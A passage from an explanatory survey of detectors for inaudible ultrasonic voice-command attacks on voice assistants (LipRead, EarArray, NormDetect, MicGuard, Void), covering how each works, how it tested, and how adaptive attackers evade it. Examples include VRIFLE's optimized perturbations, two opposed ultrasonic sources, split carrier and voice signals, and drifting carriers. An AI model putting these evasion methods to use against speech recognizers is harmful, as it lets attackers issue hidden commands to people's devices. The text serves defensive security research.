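The three features place each recording at a point in a three-dimensional space, where attacks and genuine commands form separate clusters. LipRead uses an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) as the boundary between them. The researchers calculated the false alarm rate and miss rate for many candidate ellipsoids and chose one for which the two rates were equal and as low as possible.

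The LipRead paper describes its classifier as needing no training, because a manufacturer would not have to adjust it for each device or user. But choosing the boundary from recordings is a form of fitting, and the paper does not describe a separate set of recordings for testing. The classifier uses only three features, so it is much less likely to overfit than the DolphinAttack classifier, which had more features than training examples.

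### The attacker's trade-off

Roy and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows how LipRead works and will try to remove the evidence. They considered two main ways of doing so.

The attacker could try to cancel the distortion by playing its opposite, −m(t)², as ordinary low-frequency sound along with the ultrasound. This sound would have to match the distortion at the microphone, but low-frequency sound and ultrasound travel differently, and the strength of the distortion also depends on the target's hardware. Any mismatch would leave some distortion that still follows the voice. The researchers considered an exact match almost impossible, though they included attempts at it in their tests.

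The attacker can also try to hide the correlation under noise. If the command occupies 40 to 44 kHz, the attacker can add unrelated frequencies between 44 and 46 kHz. These also mix with each other in the microphone and produce energy near 0 Hz that does not follow the voice. This noise lowers the correlation but raises the power below 50 Hz, which is also suspicious. The researchers' argument centers on this trade-off. Too much noise may also damage the command itself.

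The LipRead team made 4,000 manipulated attacks, 3,500 of them by adding random noise to a command. The other 500 used more deliberate distortions, including added frequencies, phase changes and injected low-frequency sound. All 4,000 still worked on the target device. The team compared them with 450 genuine words spoken by people with various accents, styles and loudness levels. Low-frequency power and correlation separated most of the attacks from the genuine words, but some were too close together, so the team added amplitude skew.

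The trade-off is convincing if the attacker adds noise, but less so if the attacker makes the distortion smaller to begin with. Suppose the attacker reduces m(t) to a tenth of its size but leaves the carrier alone. The command in the recording becomes 10 times weaker, and the distortion becomes 100 times weaker. If the attacker then makes the whole transmission about 3.2 times stronger, both terms become 10 times stronger, because the demodulated signal grows with the square of the ultrasound. The command is then back at its original strength, but the distortion is only a tenth of what it was.

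In theory, this reduces both the low-frequency power and the skew, and the correlation may disappear into background noise. However, it requires roughly 10 times as much carrier power, which would limit the attack's range. Zhang and colleagues found that the demodulated signal generally weakened as they reduced m(t) relative to the carrier, as the calculation predicts. Roy and colleagues do not list this method among their manipulations, so it is unclear how well LipRead would handle it.

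"Inaudible Voice Commands: The Long-Range Attack and Defense" gives no proof that LipRead detects every attack. It reports that an attempt to model the distortion and correlation mathematically failed because the frequencies and phases of real speech and the noise of real rooms were too hard to describe. It acknowledges that an attack might therefore get past the defense.

### How LipRead performed

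The team recorded 5 hours of commands from people and 7 hours of attacks sent through ultrasonic speakers, using Samsung Galaxy S6 phones and separate microphone chips of types common in consumer devices. They reported precision, which is the share of flagged recordings that are attacks, and recall, which is the share of attacks that the detector flags (100% minus the miss rate).

When the attacker did not manipulate the command, LipRead had a precision of 98% and a recall of 99%. Elsewhere the paper gives 97% and 98% for all attacks, and 99% for both measures in a normal home without much interference. The researchers also played 130 household noises at 50 to 80 dB while the voice stayed at 65 dB. Recall remained close to 100%, but precision fell slightly at the highest noise levels because the detector raised more false alarms.

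They also tested four kinds of noise designed to hide the evidence:

- white noise across all frequencies
- noise only below 50 Hz
- low-frequency noise shaped to fill the gaps between the peaks of the distortion
- tones below 50 Hz that switched on and off

None of these had much effect, and accuracy across all experiments was above 99%. This is better evidence than most detectors have, since the team tried to defeat its own defense. But the noise was mostly random or followed a fixed procedure. Attackers who create adversarial audio use a program to search for the signal that best deceives their target, and the researchers did not test LipRead this way.

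Precision depends on how common attacks are, so it may also make the detector look more practical than it is. More than half of the recorded material was attacks. If the test had the same mix, a precision of 98% and a recall of 99% imply a false alarm rate of nearly 3%. A household that gives 20 commands a day would then have one wrongly refused about every two days. If only one command in 10,000 were an attack, about 1 alarm in 290 would be real. The paper's lower and higher pairs of precision and recall figures imply false alarm rates of about 4% and 1.4%.

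Liu and colleagues, who developed the SUAD disturbance signal, object that an assistant may carry out a command before a detector raises the alarm. This could happen if the detector runs separately from the assistant. A manufacturer could prevent it by making the assistant wait for the result, but this would add some delay to every command. LipRead compares changes in power over time, so it cannot classify a command from its first instant.

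### An attack that does not carry speech

All of these tests assumed that the ultrasound carries a spoken command. Roy and colleagues warned that LipRead works only for voice signals and would not detect, for example, ultrasound that just jams a microphone. In 2024, Li, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* that an attacker can control a recognizer without sending speech.

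Their attack, VRIFLE, combines inaudible commands with adversarial audio and works while the owner is talking to the assistant. An ordinary inaudible command tends to fail then because it overlaps with the owner's voice. In the researchers' tests, the character error rate (CER) between the resulting transcript and the attacker's command was as high as 96%. VRIFLE instead sends a sound optimized to change how the recognizer transcribes whatever the owner is saying. The recognizer transcribes the mixture of the owner's voice and the demodulated sound as the attacker's command, such as "open the door". In one laboratory test from 4 m, the attack succeeded in all 120 attempts.

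Li and colleagues rebuilt LipRead from its published description and tested it on VRIFLE recordings made at different distances and angles. Its detection accuracy was 45.07% against a naive attacker, who made no attempt to avoid it. Li and colleagues do not say whether the test included genuine speech, but it probably contained only attacks, because a detector that accepted everything would score 50% in an evenly mixed test. If so, LipRead missed about 55% of the attacks.

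The three features reacted differently:

| Feature | Genuine speech | Inaudible command | VRIFLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power below 50 Hz | low | high | still raised |
| Correlation with the voice | low | high | low |
| Amplitude skew (ratio) | about 1 | well away from 1 | about 1 |

The low-frequency power remained because, as LipRead reasoned, the microphone still squares whatever ultrasound it receives. But Roy and colleagues had already found that this power is unreliable by itself, and the features meant to support it no longer did.

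The correlation failed because LipRead relies on the injected sound having the structure of a voice. VRIFLE's optimized sound has hardly any fundamental frequency or harmonics, so the ultrasound contains no voice for the low-frequency energy to correlate with. The owner's speech probably makes the problem worse, because any fundamental frequency LipRead finds in the mixture may well be the owner's, and the owner's voice did not produce the energy below 50 Hz. LipRead cannot handle a recording in which the voice is genuine and only the added sound is an attack.

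The skew test relied on an asymmetry that VRIFLE did not produce, which Li and colleagues attribute to the symmetrical waveform of their signal. They do not explain why the waveform stayed nearly symmetrical after the distortion, even though squaring adds a positive term to any signal. Skew failed to reveal the attack in these measurements, but they do not establish whether it would fail for every signal that isn't speech.

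The researchers then tested an adaptive attacker, using a program that calculated LipRead's three features while optimizing the sound and kept them close to the values for normal speech. Detection accuracy fell to 30.55%, which would mean a miss rate of about 69%. This is a much stronger test than adding random noise, because the program could search for a signal that matched normal speech on all three features and still deceived the recognizer.

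It also weakens another of Roy and colleagues' assumptions, that an attacker cannot know exactly how the signal will change on its way to the target. Li and colleagues did not need exact knowledge. They spent about eight minutes measuring how a device of the same model responded to ultrasound from 25 angles, then optimized their signal to work under all of these conditions. The measurements let them estimate what the microphone would record before they sent the signal.

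VRIFLE is harder to carry out than an ordinary inaudible command because the attacker needs access to the recognizer's inner workings, which makers of commercial assistants keep private. These experiments used DeepSpeech2, a published model. Li and colleagues do not report how often the signals adapted to evade LipRead still changed the owner's command. They expect that an attack that must also evade a detector would work on a narrower range of speech. They also do not give a detection rate for their rebuilt LipRead on ordinary inaudible commands, though their plots show that low-frequency power and skew still distinguish these commands from genuine speech.

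VRIFLE's developers think detectors based on how ultrasound itself behaves may be more effective against their attack, but the two prototypes they cite need hardware that compact devices lack. They expect that an adaptive attacker could evade detectors that look only for features in the recording, just as their own adaptive attack evaded LipRead.

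## Comparing loudness across several microphones (EarArray)

*EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that compares the loudness of a command at several microphones on the same device. Speech reaches all of them at similar strength, while an inaudible command is much stronger on the side facing the attacker. A detector that uses a single recording depends on the attacker's signal and the microphone that receives it, whereas this method depends on how ultrasound travels through a room, which is harder for an attacker to change.

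Zhang and Ji had also worked on DolphinAttack, and their team wanted a method that did not rely on how a particular microphone distorts sound. They had found that amplitude skew, one of LipRead's features, revealed attacks on a Galaxy S6 Edge+ but not on an iPhone 4s or SE.

### Why ultrasound arrives unevenly

Sound weakens as it spreads out, equally at every frequency. Air also absorbs some of the sound, more at high frequencies than at low ones. Solid objects cast acoustic shadows. Long waves bend around an object and fill in the shadow behind it (diffraction), but short waves mostly do not.

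A sound's wavelength is its speed divided by its frequency, so it is about 69 cm at 500 Hz and about 1.4 cm at 25 kHz. A smart speaker 10 cm wide is therefore about a seventh of a wavelength across at 500 Hz and about seven wavelengths across at 25 kHz.

The shadow affects loudness far more than absorption does. Air absorbs roughly 1 dB per meter at 25 kHz, or 0.1 dB across the width of the speaker. In a shorter summary of the work, Zhang and Ji also attribute the differences in loudness mainly to the surface of the device. The team simulated a 10 cm cylinder at 30 to 180 cm from a sound source. The 500 Hz sound surrounded the cylinder almost evenly, while the 25 kHz sound was strong in front, weaker at the sides and nearly absent behind.

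The microphone's filter removes the ultrasound before the software can measure it, but the demodulated command keeps the difference in strength. Suppose a fraction hᵢ of the sound's amplitude reaches microphone i. Leaving out distortion, the microphone records

speech: hᵢ·m(t)

inaudible command: A₂·hᵢ²·m(t)

The nonlinearity squares hᵢ. A microphone that receives half the amplitude of its neighbor records speech at half strength but an inaudible command at a quarter, so a 6 dB difference becomes 12 dB. This squaring, which the model in the EarArray paper leaves out, should help the defender. However, A₂ can vary between microphones, and a mismatch could exaggerate or hide the difference.

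To check the simulation, the researchers played a 500 Hz tone to five microphones, first as ordinary sound and then on a 25 kHz carrier. At 30 cm, the variance in power across the microphones was 0.17 to 0.5 for the audible tone and 0.65 to 1 for the ultrasound, depending on the angle. At longer distances, the ranges were 0.15 to 0.62 and 0.57 to 1. These overlap slightly, so a single threshold on the variance would probably misclassify some sounds.

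### From microphone power to a decision

EarArray keeps only the frequencies between 50 Hz and 2 kHz, the expected range of speech. Even the shortest waves in this range, at 2 kHz, are 17 cm long, so genuine speech bends around the device fairly well. The software discards pauses and cuts the rest into overlapping 0.4-second windows. For each window, it calculates the total power in this range at every microphone, called the band power.

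Two of the three features measure how unevenly this power is spread: the range, which is the highest band power minus the lowest, and the standard deviation. These invented values show how they behave, with the loudest microphone set to 1:

| | Front | Top | Left | Right | Back | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine speech | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
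| Inaudible command | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

The third feature is the correlation between the frequency spectra of the two microphones that differ most in power. EarArray compares spectra instead of waveforms because a sound reaches the microphones at slightly different times, which would lower the correlation between waveforms even for genuine speech. Correlation does not depend on overall loudness, so it falls only if the spectra have different shapes. This can happen in an attack because the microphone in the shadow records mostly background noise.

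A support vector machine, the type of classifier that the DolphinAttack team used, combines the three features. The EarArray team trained it on audible and inaudible commands from different positions, and the inaudible ones used several carrier frequencies.

EarArray also estimates the direction an attack came from. Smart speakers usually locate a voice from small differences in when it reaches each microphone, but this requires a clear signal at several microphones. EarArray assumes that the attacker is on the side of the loudest microphone and reports one of four directions. The user can then look in that direction for a window or wall that the attacker might be behind.

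### Tests on purpose-built arrays

The team built a cylinder 15 cm tall and 10 cm wide to represent a smart speaker. It had five microphones, one in the center of the top and four evenly spaced around the side, just below the top edge. A second prototype, a flat box the size of a phone, had microphones on its top, back and bottom.

For the genuine commands, 25 volunteers aged 20 to 29 spoke five phrases, such as "Turn on airplane mode", into ordinary phones. The researchers played the 500 resulting recordings to the cylinder through a small Bluetooth speaker. For the attacks, they sent commands through ultrasonic speakers on carriers of 25, 32 and 40 kHz.

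EarArray correctly classified about 99% of samples overall. Accuracy was highest, at 99.14%, with the 40 kHz carrier, which fits the theory that shorter waves cast sharper shadows. Performance showed no clear trend between 30 cm and 3 m, although at 3 m the ultrasound was too weak to control an assistant. Across different attack volumes, accuracy ranged from 96.5% to 100%, with 100% for the quietest command that a device could still recognize. The phone prototype, lying on a table 90 cm from the source, stayed above 96.8% accuracy. It did worst at angles where its three microphones received signals of the most similar strength.

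At 60 cm, the direction estimate was always correct in three of the four quadrants and correct 97.89% of the time in the fourth. The researchers traced the errors to one microphone that was less sensitive than the others. The same microphone also slightly increased false alarms at two angles. These errors weaken the paper's claim that the method does not depend on microphone hardware. The researchers suggest adjusting each microphone's gain to compensate.

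The team also played recorded noise from streets, restaurants, offices, cars and shopping malls, at up to 85 dB. They report that the noise slightly reduced the share of attacks detected. They explain that loud noise makes the sound around the device uneven, but this should cause false alarms instead of missed attacks, so it is unclear which kind of error a noisy home would produce.

The error rates also appear to describe individual windows instead of whole commands. If each 0.4-second window overlaps the next by half, a two-second command contains nine windows. If an assistant refused a command after one suspicious window, a 1% false alarm rate per window could become as much as 9% per command. A majority vote would avoid most of these errors, but the paper does not give a rule for combining windows. Its results on window length are inconsistent. The AUC was 99% with 0.4-second windows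 and 96% with 0.6-second windows, but in a separate test, accuracy stayed above 99% for all windows longer than 0.4 seconds.

### Two sources on opposite sides

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways an adaptive attacker might make the sound more even. In one test, they hid the ultrasonic speaker behind a cylinder the size of the device. Accuracy fell to 97.7% at one distance and was 100% at the others. In another, they placed the device near the corner of a room, where reflections from two walls might fill in the shadow. Accuracy stayed between 97.8% and 100%.

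The third method worked better. Two ultrasonic speakers faced the device from opposite sides and played the same command at the same time, so that each filled the shadow left by the other. When both speakers were 60 cm away, accuracy fell to 91.1% and EarArray detected only 85.7% of attacks.

The speakers need not be equally far from the device, because the attack depends on how strong each sound is when it arrives. An attacker with one speaker at 60 cm and another at 100 cm could compensate by playing the farther one about 4.4 dB louder.

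Roy and colleagues had found the same weakness while developing LipRead. They designed a detector for the Echo and Google Home, whose microphones are about 7.3 cm apart, based on the steepest difference in amplitude between pairs of microphones. It reliably distinguished attacks from speech until they aimed two roughly synchronized ultrasonic beams at the device from opposite directions. The difference then resembled that of genuine speech, and Alexa still accepted the command, treating the two signals as echoes. They imagined two attackers doing this from opposite sides of a house, and abandoned the method partly for this reason.

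They did not report a detection rate, so it is hard to say how much better EarArray did. Its extra microphones may explain why it still caught most two-source attacks. Sound from sources in front and behind should be weaker at the left and right sides, where EarArray also has microphones. Speakers on all four sides might remove that difference too, but the EarArray team tested only two.

An attacker could also split the signal. In the long-range attack by Roy and colleagues, some speakers play the carrier and others play the voice bands, and the microphone produces the command by multiplying them. The strength of the command at microphone i is then proportional to

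cᵢ·vᵢ

where cᵢ and vᵢ are the received strengths of the carrier and the voice signal. Suppose the carrier comes from the front and the voice signal from behind. The front microphone might receive all of the carrier and 10% of the voice signal, and the back microphone the reverse. Both would record the command at 10% strength, with no difference for EarArray to detect. The attacker would need more power to compensate for the loss, and would have to use single-sideband modulation so that the command's loudness did not depend on the timing between the two signals. Neither team reports trying this, but the calculation suggests that two opposed sources could do more damage than the EarArray test showed.

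Zhang and colleagues suggest a more elaborate microphone layout as a remedy. For example, diaphragms could face away from the openings so that ultrasound weakens before reaching them. That would also make the attack itself harder, but it would require new hardware, which EarArray was meant to avoid.

An attack during the owner's speech could also be harder to detect, because the owner's voice adds similar power at every microphone. One such attack, VRIFLE, changes how a recognizer transcribes the owner's words. It travels on ultrasound, so its power should still differ between microphones. But if the owner's voice added 1.00 to each value for the inaudible command in the table above, the back microphone would receive about half the power of the front one, instead of a twentieth. The EarArray tests did not include attacks that overlap with speech.

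### From prototypes to products

The researchers used prototypes because they could not record from each microphone separately on commercial devices. Some Android apps could record in stereo, and the iPhone XS could do so only in videos. The assistants themselves can use all the microphones, so manufacturers, but not outside developers, could add EarArray through a software update.

Even a manufacturer might find that its microphones are poorly placed for EarArray. The EarArray paper lists five smart speakers, including an Amazon Echo with seven microphones and a Google Home with two, all with their microphones on the top surface. The device's body blocks less sound there than on the far side of the cylinder, where the prototype had a microphone. Most of the phones on the list have three or four microphones on different sides, which suits the method better, but the Huawei P40 Pro and Galaxy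 Note8 have only two, and EarArray needs at least three.

Another problem is that people often hold phones close to the mouth, which could make a genuine command look like an attack. If the bottom microphone is 5 cm from the user's lips and the top one is 20 cm away, the spreading of sound alone makes the voice about 12 dB weaker at the top. The tests did not cover this case, since the closest genuine commands came from 30 cm and no one held the phone prototype.

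The tests also left out some forms of inaudible command. Near-ultrasound at 16 kHz has a wavelength of about 2 cm, so a smart speaker should still cast an acoustic shadow, but a NUIT attack can come from the device's own loudspeaker, only centimeters from its microphones. Liu and colleagues attach their transmitter to the underside of a table, and the vibrations spread through the tabletop and enter the air close to the phone. The differences in loudness across the microphones may therefore be quite unlike those produced by a distant source.

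EarArray can't detect adversarial audio or an ordinary recording of the owner, since both travel as audible sound. By design, it treated every recorded command from the Bluetooth speaker as genuine speech. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) also uses differences between microphones, but to distinguish people from loudspeakers. Its experiments used development boards that record six or eight microphones separately. Similar boards would let researchers test EarArray on circular layouts closer to those of commercial smart speakers, including against two sources.

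## Learning what normal recordings look like (NormDetect and MicGuard)

The detectors NormDetect and MicGuard learn only from genuine recordings. Each builds a model of normal sound and rejects commands that differ too much from it, so its developers did not have to predict how an attack would look on every device. Unlike EarArray, both need only one microphone.

### Why attacks differ from phone to phone

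The same ultrasound leaves different traces on different devices because their microphones, amplifiers and filters differ. Liu and colleagues, who developed MicGuard, sent commands on a 32 kHz carrier to several devices. The recording from an iPhone XR contained a steady 16 kHz tone throughout, but the one from an iPhone 6s did not. A detector trained on attacks against the XR might learn to rely on that tone and miss attacks on the 6s.

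Roy and colleagues designed LipRead to avoid this problem, but a later test suggests they only partly succeeded. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) rebuilt LipRead and tested it on nine phones in a quiet laboratory. LipRead worked more than 90% of the time on five of them, but less than 63.3% of the time on the other four.

A manufacturer could record attacks on every model it sells, at many carrier frequencies and power levels, but would have to start again with each new model. Anomaly detection avoids this work because a program is trained on many normal recordings and scores each new one by how much it differs from them. Genuine speech is easy to collect, and public collections already contain thousands of hours of it.

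*Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, a paper on security software in general, explains that a detector trained without attack data is unaffected when attacks change but loses more accuracy when normal data change. In a voice assistant, normal data might change when the owner buys a Bluetooth headset that cuts off high frequencies, or when a software update alters the phone's noise suppression. Such a detector also protects against new attacks only if they still look abnormal.

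### How NormDetect scores a recording

Li and colleagues built NormDetect on the observation that genuine recordings have similar patterns of energy over time and frequency, while attacks vary. The software converts a recording into a spectrum, which shows how strong each frequency is, then compresses the spectrum into a much shorter list of numbers called features.

Next, it replaces the new features with the most similar ones from a store of standard features learned from genuine speech. It then rebuilds the spectrum from these replacements. The suspicion score is the difference between the rebuilt spectrum and the original.

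Without the replacement step, a program that is good at compressing and rebuilding spectra might also rebuild an attack accurately and give it a low score. NormDetect has to build everything out of normal parts, so it should rebuild an attack poorly.

A simplified example with invented numbers leaves out the compression and divides the spectrum into three bands. The store contains two normal patterns, and each value is the percentage of a recording's power in that band:

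| | Low | Middle | High | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pattern A | 60 | 30 | 10 | |
| Stored pattern B | 30 | 50 | 20 | |
| Genuine command | 58 | 31 | 11 | 6 |
| Inaudible command | 70 | 30 | 0 | 200 |

Pattern A is the closest match for both commands. Rebuilding the genuine command from it gives errors of 2, 1 and 1, for a total squared error of 6. The inaudible command has no power in the high band, but its rebuilt version does, so its error is 200. The paper on the metamaterial attack likewise describes NormDetect as detecting features that attack recordings lack.

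Li and colleagues tested NormDetect on 383,320 recordings from 24 smart devices. The average AUC was 99.48%, so a randomly chosen genuine command would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen attack in about 1 of 192 pairs. The EER was 2.23%. If this is an average of separate EERs for the 24 devices, each device had its own threshold, and a single threshold for all of them would probably cause more errors.

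### MicGuard's quick check for a carrier

The first of MicGuard's two stages looks for a steady tone like the one that appeared on the iPhone XR. That tone was the attacker's carrier, which the microphone's digital converter had moved to a lower frequency.

If a tone above half the sampling rate reaches the converter, it does not simply disappear. It appears at a false frequency, an effect called aliasing. For a tone at frequency f and a sampling rate fₛ, the false frequency is

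|f − k·fₛ|

where k is the whole number that brings the result below half the sampling rate. For a 32 kHz carrier and a sampling rate of 48 kHz, k is 1:

|32 − 48| = 16 kHz

Between one measurement and the next, a 32 kHz tone completes two thirds of a cycle and a 16 kHz tone completes one third. If both start at their peak, the converter measures 1, −½, −½, 1 and so on for both. Because the stored numbers are identical, no software could tell the two tones apart. By the same formula, a 25 kHz carrier would appear at 23 kHz and a 40 kHz carrier at 8 kHz.

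The low-pass filter should remove the carrier before it reaches the converter, but real filters weaken sound gradually above their cutoff, so part of a strong carrier can get through. Liu and colleagues also found the tone on two dedicated voice recorders, which they attribute to professional recording equipment filtering high frequencies less strictly. Stricter filters would remove the tone that the check relies on. When Ling and colleagues recorded near-ultrasound on three devices, it remained in the recording from a Redmi Note 12, but the filters in an iPhone 14 Pro and a Hikvision device removed it.

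To find the carrier, MicGuard divides the recording into short overlapping pieces and calculates the spectrum of each. This produces a grid with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis, where a steady tone forms a horizontal line. The software compares each row with a flat line and picks the closest match. If the match is close enough and the row's slope is near zero, it rejects the recording immediately.

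A genuine recording of a single tone would also fail this check, so the researchers suggest letting users turn the check off for such recordings. A constant whine from a power supply might also cause a failure, but the user would be less likely to know why the assistant had stopped responding.

The check mainly saves time. On a graphics card, it cut MicGuard's average processing time from 91.2 to 55.0 milliseconds and raised accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. It is unclear how the check worked on the main test recordings, which the team describes as sampled at 16 kHz. Recordings sampled at that rate hold nothing above 8 kHz, so they could not contain the 16 kHz tone from the example.

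### Measuring disorder in the spectrum

MicGuard's second stage handles recordings without a visible carrier. Liu and colleagues argue that passing ultrasound through a circuit designed for audible sound adds harmonics and other unwanted energy, which makes the spectrum less orderly. They measured this disorder with entropy, which is higher when a signal is less predictable. In their first measurements, average entropy was 0.08 for the original audio and at least 0.36 for each type of attack.

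A single number for a whole recording could hide a brief disturbance, so MicGuard slides a small window over the grid and calculates the entropy at each position. The type it uses, power spectrum entropy, depends on how evenly the power is spread. In its usual form, with pᵢ for the share of power in cell i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ·log₂(pᵢ)

If one of four cells holds 97% of the power and the others hold 1% each, as might happen on a clear harmonic of a voice, H is 0.24. If each holds 25%, H is 2, the maximum for four cells. The H values form a map of how orderly each part of the recording is.

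MicGuard then treats the map as a picture. A neural network already trained on photographs extracts features from it, and a second network adjusts these so that genuine recordings lie close together. The software stores the adjusted features of its training recordings as a memory bank and calculates their mean and how they vary. The suspicion score of a new recording is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean. With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations between the recording's value and the mean. If genuine recordings average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a recording with a value of 16 has a score of 3. With many features, the distance also accounts for which ones normally rise and fall together.

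The team built the memory from 2,438 clips in LibriSpeech, a public collection of English audiobook recordings. It used no attack recordings and none from the devices it wanted to protect. But attack recordings still influenced the design, because the team tested three types of entropy and chose the one that best separated genuine recordings from attacks.

The result depended on the entropy map. When the team gave the same memory system an ordinary spectrum instead, accuracy fell from 99.37% to 76.22%. A program that rejected every recording would have scored about 91%, because about 91% of the test recordings were attacks.

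### How MicGuard performed

Liu and colleagues tested MicGuard on 16 devices: six phones, two tablets, four recorders and four bare microphone sensors. None was a smart speaker. Twenty volunteers provided 31,844 genuine recordings, and the team made 333,655 attack recordings with ultrasound, lasers and electromagnetic waves. The ultrasound attacks used carriers of 25, 32 and 40 kHz.

By default, the attacking equipment was 15 cm from the device, in an office with 30 dB of background noise. The AUC averaged 98.8% across all attacks. For ultrasound alone, it ranged from 97.86% to 99.64% across the devices and three power levels. This is good evidence that the method works on unfamiliar hardware, since none of the data in the memory came from these devices.

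Noise made MicGuard somewhat less accurate, lowering its average AUC to 96.79% with 70 dB of white noise and 95.90% with 70 dB of background speech. The researchers explain that added noise resembles the disorder MicGuard measures, so the software rejects more genuine commands. Background speech may also hide traces of the attack. A television or a family conversation could therefore make MicGuard both reject genuine commands and miss attacks.

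In a separate test, the team moved the ultrasonic speakers up to 60 cm away and up to 45 degrees off to the side, increasing the power or adding speakers where necessary. The miss rate among attacks that worked never exceeded 0.22%. Still, 60 cm is much less than the 7.6 m Roy and colleagues reached with their speaker array, and a distant attack through a noisy room might leave different traces.

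The MicGuard paper uses "false positive rate" to mean the miss rate, the share of attacks that the system accepts. In most security research, a false positive is a harmless event that sets off an alarm, so readers could mistake the paper's average of 0.113% from the position tests for a very low false alarm rate. In the paper's comparison of different designs, the miss rate was 0.60% and the false alarm rate, which the paper calls the "false rejection rate", was 0.90%.

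On a Huawei P40 phone, MicGuard took an average of 231.4 milliseconds to return a result. If the assistant held each command until then, users would wait almost a quarter of a second longer.

### False alarms in an ordinary home

An EER of 2.23% is low for a research detector, but it would be noticeable at home. A household that gives 30 commands a day would on average have

30 × 0.0223 = 0.67

commands wrongly refused each day, or about two every three days. Over a year, this adds up to about 244. The household would have at least one false alarm on roughly half of all days, if the errors were independent.

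A month of 30 days contains 900 commands, which gives the following comparison:

| | False alarm rate | Wrong refusals per month | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormDetect at its EER | 2.23% | 20 | 2.23% |
| MicGuard in its design comparison | 0.90% | 8 | 0.60% |
| Target of one refusal per month | 0.11% | 1 | unknown |

The teams used different devices and recordings, so the first two rows do not show that MicGuard is the better detector. The third row shows a target that a manufacturer might want and could reach by raising the threshold, but the detector would then miss more attacks, and neither the EER nor the AUC shows how many more.

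False alarms would probably not be spread evenly among users either. If a detector classifies a child's voice or a noisy kitchen as abnormal, it may reject the same person's commands repeatedly while everyone else has no trouble. After an occasional false alarm, the user can repeat the command and lose only a few seconds. Repeating it would help little if the user's voice or room caused the error, and that user might well turn the detector off.

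### Attackers who know about the detector

Liu and colleagues considered an attacker who knows exactly how MicGuard works and optimizes a signal to pass as normal. They did not test this attack, but they argue that it would fail in practice because any signal injected through ultrasound leaves disorder in the recording.

The argument shows that an attacker cannot avoid all distortion, but the attacker only needs a score below the threshold to pass the detector. LipRead also relied on an unavoidable effect, and VRIFLE, an attack optimized to account for LipRead's features, got past it most of the time. MicGuard should be harder to model than LipRead's three features, since its score depends on an entire map. But it consists largely of neural networks, which suit the gradient calculations attackers use, and anyone can download LibriSpeech and the network trained on photographs. An attacker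 could build a copy, measure how the target's phone model responds to ultrasound, and search for a command with a low score.

A less skilled attacker could use trial and error. At a miss rate of 0.60%, about one attack in 167 gets through. The attacker could buy the same phone as the victim's, vary the voice, carrier and power until a recording passed, and use that version against the victim. This would work well only if a miss depends mainly on the signal and the phone rather than on random noise.

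The quick check for a carrier looks even easier to evade. It searches for a horizontal line, but the carrier does not have to stay at one frequency. If φ(t) is the phase of a carrier whose frequency drifts, squaring the attack signal gives

((1 + m(t))·cos φ(t))² = ½(1 + m(t))² + ½(1 + m(t))²·cos 2φ(t)

The first term contains the command and does not depend on φ(t), so the microphone recovers the same speech whether or not the carrier is steady. An unsteady carrier's trace would move across many rows of the grid instead of forming a line in one row. Most microphones respond unevenly to different ultrasonic frequencies, so a large drift would add some distortion, and the second stage might still detect the attack.

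VRIFLE's developers, several of whom helped build NormDetect, expect an adaptive attacker to get past NormDetect and other detectors.

No one appears to have independently tested either detector, even against naive attackers. The developers of the metamaterial attack discussed NormDetect in 2025 but rebuilt LipRead instead. MicGuard's developers, Liu and colleagues, compared their system with NormDetect only by listing the features of each. They list NormDetect as needing data from the device it protects, but its developers, Li and colleagues, describe a universal model that does not rely on samples from specific devices.

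## Checking that a live person is present and speaking (Void and VAuth)

Inaudible commands come from ultrasonic speakers, while adversarial audio, replayed recordings and synthetic voices come from ordinary loudspeakers. A defense that accepted only live human speech could therefore reject them all.

A check for a live speaker can miss two kinds of attack. An intruder who shouts through an open window is a live speaker, and an attack like VRIFLE adds a sound while the owner is speaking. Voice matching checks who is speaking, not whether the speech is live, so a recording of the owner can pass it.

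Liveness checks such as Void and ArrayID judge the sound itself. Presence checks such as VAuth and the Virtual Security Button use another sensor.

### How Void recognizes a loudspeaker

*Void* (Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) is a liveness check that needs only one ordinary microphone. It measures how a recording's power is spread across frequencies. In one example, about 70% of a live voice's power was below 1 kHz, while the same share of power for a voice played through a phone speaker extended up to about 4 kHz. The researchers suggest that cheap speakers boost certain frequencies because their makers favor volume over accuracy. Better speakers produce a more natural spread, but with fewer sharp peaks at low frequencies than a live voice.

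Void adds up the power at each frequency over the whole command and groups the results into bands about 100 Hz wide. It then calculates 97 features of four kinds:

- the power in each of the lowest 48 bands, up to about 5 kHz
- how close the running total of power is to a straight line
- the number and positions of the strongest peaks, and the shape of a curve fitted to the low bands
- coefficients that predict each sample of the recording from earlier ones, which summarize the whole spectrum

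The running total starts at the lowest frequency and adds one band at a time. For a live voice it rises steeply and then levels off, while for a phone speaker it rises almost steadily. Void describes the shape of this curve with two numbers. The first, ρ, is the correlation between frequency and the running total, and equals 1 for a straight line. The second, q, comes from a quadratic fit and is larger when the curve bends more. In the researchers' example, the live voice had a ρ of 0.80 and a q of 38.18, and the phone speaker had a ρ of 0.97 and a q of 9.88.

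A support vector machine combines the features. On a server, Void needed 0.035 seconds and 2 MB of memory per command, compared with 0.27 seconds and 304 MB for a leading deep-learning detector. Engineers at a large voice assistant company had told the team that they usually reject anything that adds a delay of 0.1 seconds or more.

### Why the error rate rose from 0.3% to 11.6%

Ahmed and colleagues tested Void on their own recordings and on a public collection from ASVspoof 2017, a competition to detect replayed speech:

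| | Own recordings | ASVspoof 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recordings | 10,209 | 3,565 |
| Replayed recordings | 244,964 | 14,465 |
| People | 120 | 42 |
| Playback devices | 15 | 26 |
| EER | 0.3% | 11.6% |

If a household gives 20 commands a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean one wrong refusal about every 17 days, and a rate of 11.6% would mean more than two a day.

Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers divided the data. They split their own recordings at random into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the other, so the same people and loudspeakers appeared in both training and testing. The ASVspoof rules require testing on people absent from the training data. The ASVspoof collection also includes studio equipment, which distorts sound less, and its 16 kHz sampling rate removes everything above 8 kHz.

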